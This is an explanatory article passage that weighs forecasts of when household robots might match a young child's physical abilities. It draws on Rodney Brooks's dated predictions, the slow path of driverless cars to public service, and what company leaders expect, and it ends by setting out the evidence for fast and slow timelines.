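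Brooks expects more data of the current kind to be of limited use for dexterity. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing, because their methods largely ignore forces and inertia. If he is right, the failure rate would level off however many hours of data they added. The household challenges are evidence against a strong version of this view, since robots completed them without force sensors. But the robots were unreliable, as one would expect if they lacked information about forces.

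### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to get from an impressive demonstration to a public service. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University travelled about 4,600 kilometres from Pittsburgh to San Diego. A computer steered for 98% of the way, while people worked the accelerator and brakes. On Moravec's scale, the computer was about as powerful as a housefly's nervous system. The same year, Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues sent a car more than 1,500 kilometres from Bavaria to Denmark and back, mostly under computer control.

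Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. It had thus taken 25 years to automate the last 2% of the steering and everything that a highway drive doesn't involve. Progress over that period was uneven. In 2004 no vehicle got further than 12 kilometres in a desert race of about 230 kilometres, but a year later five vehicles completed a 212-kilometre course.

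Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that executives and others made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true.

At the start of 2026, Waymo operated in five American metropolitan areas and planned to add five more cities that year. Estimates from August 2025 put its fleet at about 1,800 cars. Its service looks driverless to a passenger, but the cars can send remote staff requests for advice. Waymo also pays gig workers about 20 dollars for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

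A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars could depend on this help. The cars can treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that this is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and sent so many requests that replies were delayed, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

Brooks himself encountered an empty Waymo on a steep street. A delivery driver was unloading a pallet that stuck out beyond the side of a truck, and the car tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks kept it back by walking towards it. He thinks any human driver would have turned round after realising that the truck would leave uphill. The car eventually turned round, probably after a remote worker told it where to go.

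Self-driving cars are an imperfect guide to home robots, whose work is harder in some ways and easier in others. Home robots have to touch nearly everything they work on, whereas cars have to avoid touching things. Roads also have lanes and traffic rules, and companies can map them in advance. But a driving mistake can kill someone, while a household mistake such as dropping a towel is easy to fix. Rivière and Denain think a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. Home robots might therefore go on sale much sooner after their first good demonstrations than cars did, especially if people can help them remotely, even if they are still less capable than a four-year-old.

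### What roboticists and companies forecast

Brooks has worked on robots for decades, founded several robot companies, and published dated forecasts in January 2018 that he reviews every year. These are the ones closest to a child's abilities:

| Ability | Earliest date in his forecast | His assessment in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | Laboratory 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet |
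| Dexterous hands that are generally available | 2030, and he hopes by 2040 | Very slow progress, except with suction grippers |
| Helping elderly people physically with several tasks | 2028 | Demonstrations of single tasks only |
| Carrying a package from a vehicle into a house | Laboratory 2025, in use 2028 | No demonstration, and he expects none in use this decade |
| Understanding people as a six-year-old does | After 2050 | No change |

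In 2025 he added that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He concedes that it may improve markedly before then, but not in the way enthusiasts for humanoid robots expect.

Brooks concludes that his forecasts have been slightly too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 thought they were pessimistic. This conclusion depends partly on his definitions. He predicted that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off anywhere in a city area before 2032, and by 2025 Waymo had a service that looked much like one. He doesn't fully count it because people help the cars remotely. He also has a stake in the debate, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots rather than walking humanoids. Figure's trial in 30 homes came after his January review and is real progress with chores, but it didn't test whether a robot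 can climb stairs or open unfamiliar doors.

Brooks's general reason for caution, given in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, is that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he recalls an idea he contributed to 40 years earlier, which took 30 years to start becoming practical and is now central to drones and mobile robots. For today's robot models, counting from RT-2 in 2023 would put solid laboratory demonstrations between 2033 and 2043, while counting from AlexNet in 2012 would put them between 2022 and 2032. His rule depends on the choice of starting point as much as the count of leaps does.

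Some company leaders expect much faster progress. In September 2025 Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said his median estimate was about five years until a robot could run a household by itself. In January 2026 Elon Musk said Tesla would probably be selling its humanoid, Optimus, to the public by the end of 2027, which is a forecast about sales rather than ability.

The boldest forecast Brooks cites is from the head of a humanoid robot company, who expects 10% of American households to have a humanoid by 2030, or about 13 million robots. If homes had 10,000 of them at the end of 2026, the number would have to grow sixfold every year to reach that total. Brooks calculates that SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew 38% a year over eight years, which he considers very fast for any complex technology. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots to 13 million would take about 22 years.

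Brooks quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article in which several other leaders tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, who heads Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s, because the idea was right but the technology wasn't ready.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence are a poor substitute for forecasts about robots, because some widely quoted ones mainly concern non-physical work. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question about "weakly general" AI that software could satisfy without a body, by holding a conversation, answering exam questions and playing an old video game. A second Metaculus question also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and forecasters have generally expected AI to meet that standard years later. A robot that could build the car might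 still be unable to find its way around a stranger's house.

### Where the fast and slow forecasts differ

| | Fast case: around 2030 | Slow case: well after 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Skills learned in many homes carry over to new chores | Each new kind of chore needs its own practice |
| Touch | Cameras and more demonstrations can largely replace it | Robots need new hands and must learn about forces |
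| Reliability | Robots learn to notice and repair their mistakes | Rare situations take decades to deal with, as they did for cars |
| Human help | Remote workers cover a shrinking share of failures | Remote workers hide how much robots still can't do |

The most important disagreement is whether robots' practice at some chores carries over to new ones. If it does, every hour recorded in any home helps with all chores, and the growth in recordings could bring broad competence within years. Otherwise, companies will have to train robots one chore at a time, as Sunday Robotics has done with laundry.

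Figure's results support the fast case, since broad earlier training made its robots far more successful in unfamiliar homes. So does Anthropic's finding that the strongest general language models, when supervising a specialised robot model, already improve results somewhat on tasks the specialised model can't do alone. RoboDojo supports the slow case, because specialised models nearly always failed when a new instruction called for familiar movements. Figure's trial also tested robots only in new homes, not on new chores.

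A company could test the premise by keeping whole chores out of the training data. For example, it could train robots on laundry, toys and beds in a growing number of homes, then have them clear a table. If the robots got better at clearing tables as they practised the other chores, a date near 2030 would become much more plausible. If their success rate at clearing tables stayed close to zero while they improved at the practised chores, the time needed would depend on how many different chores a home contains.
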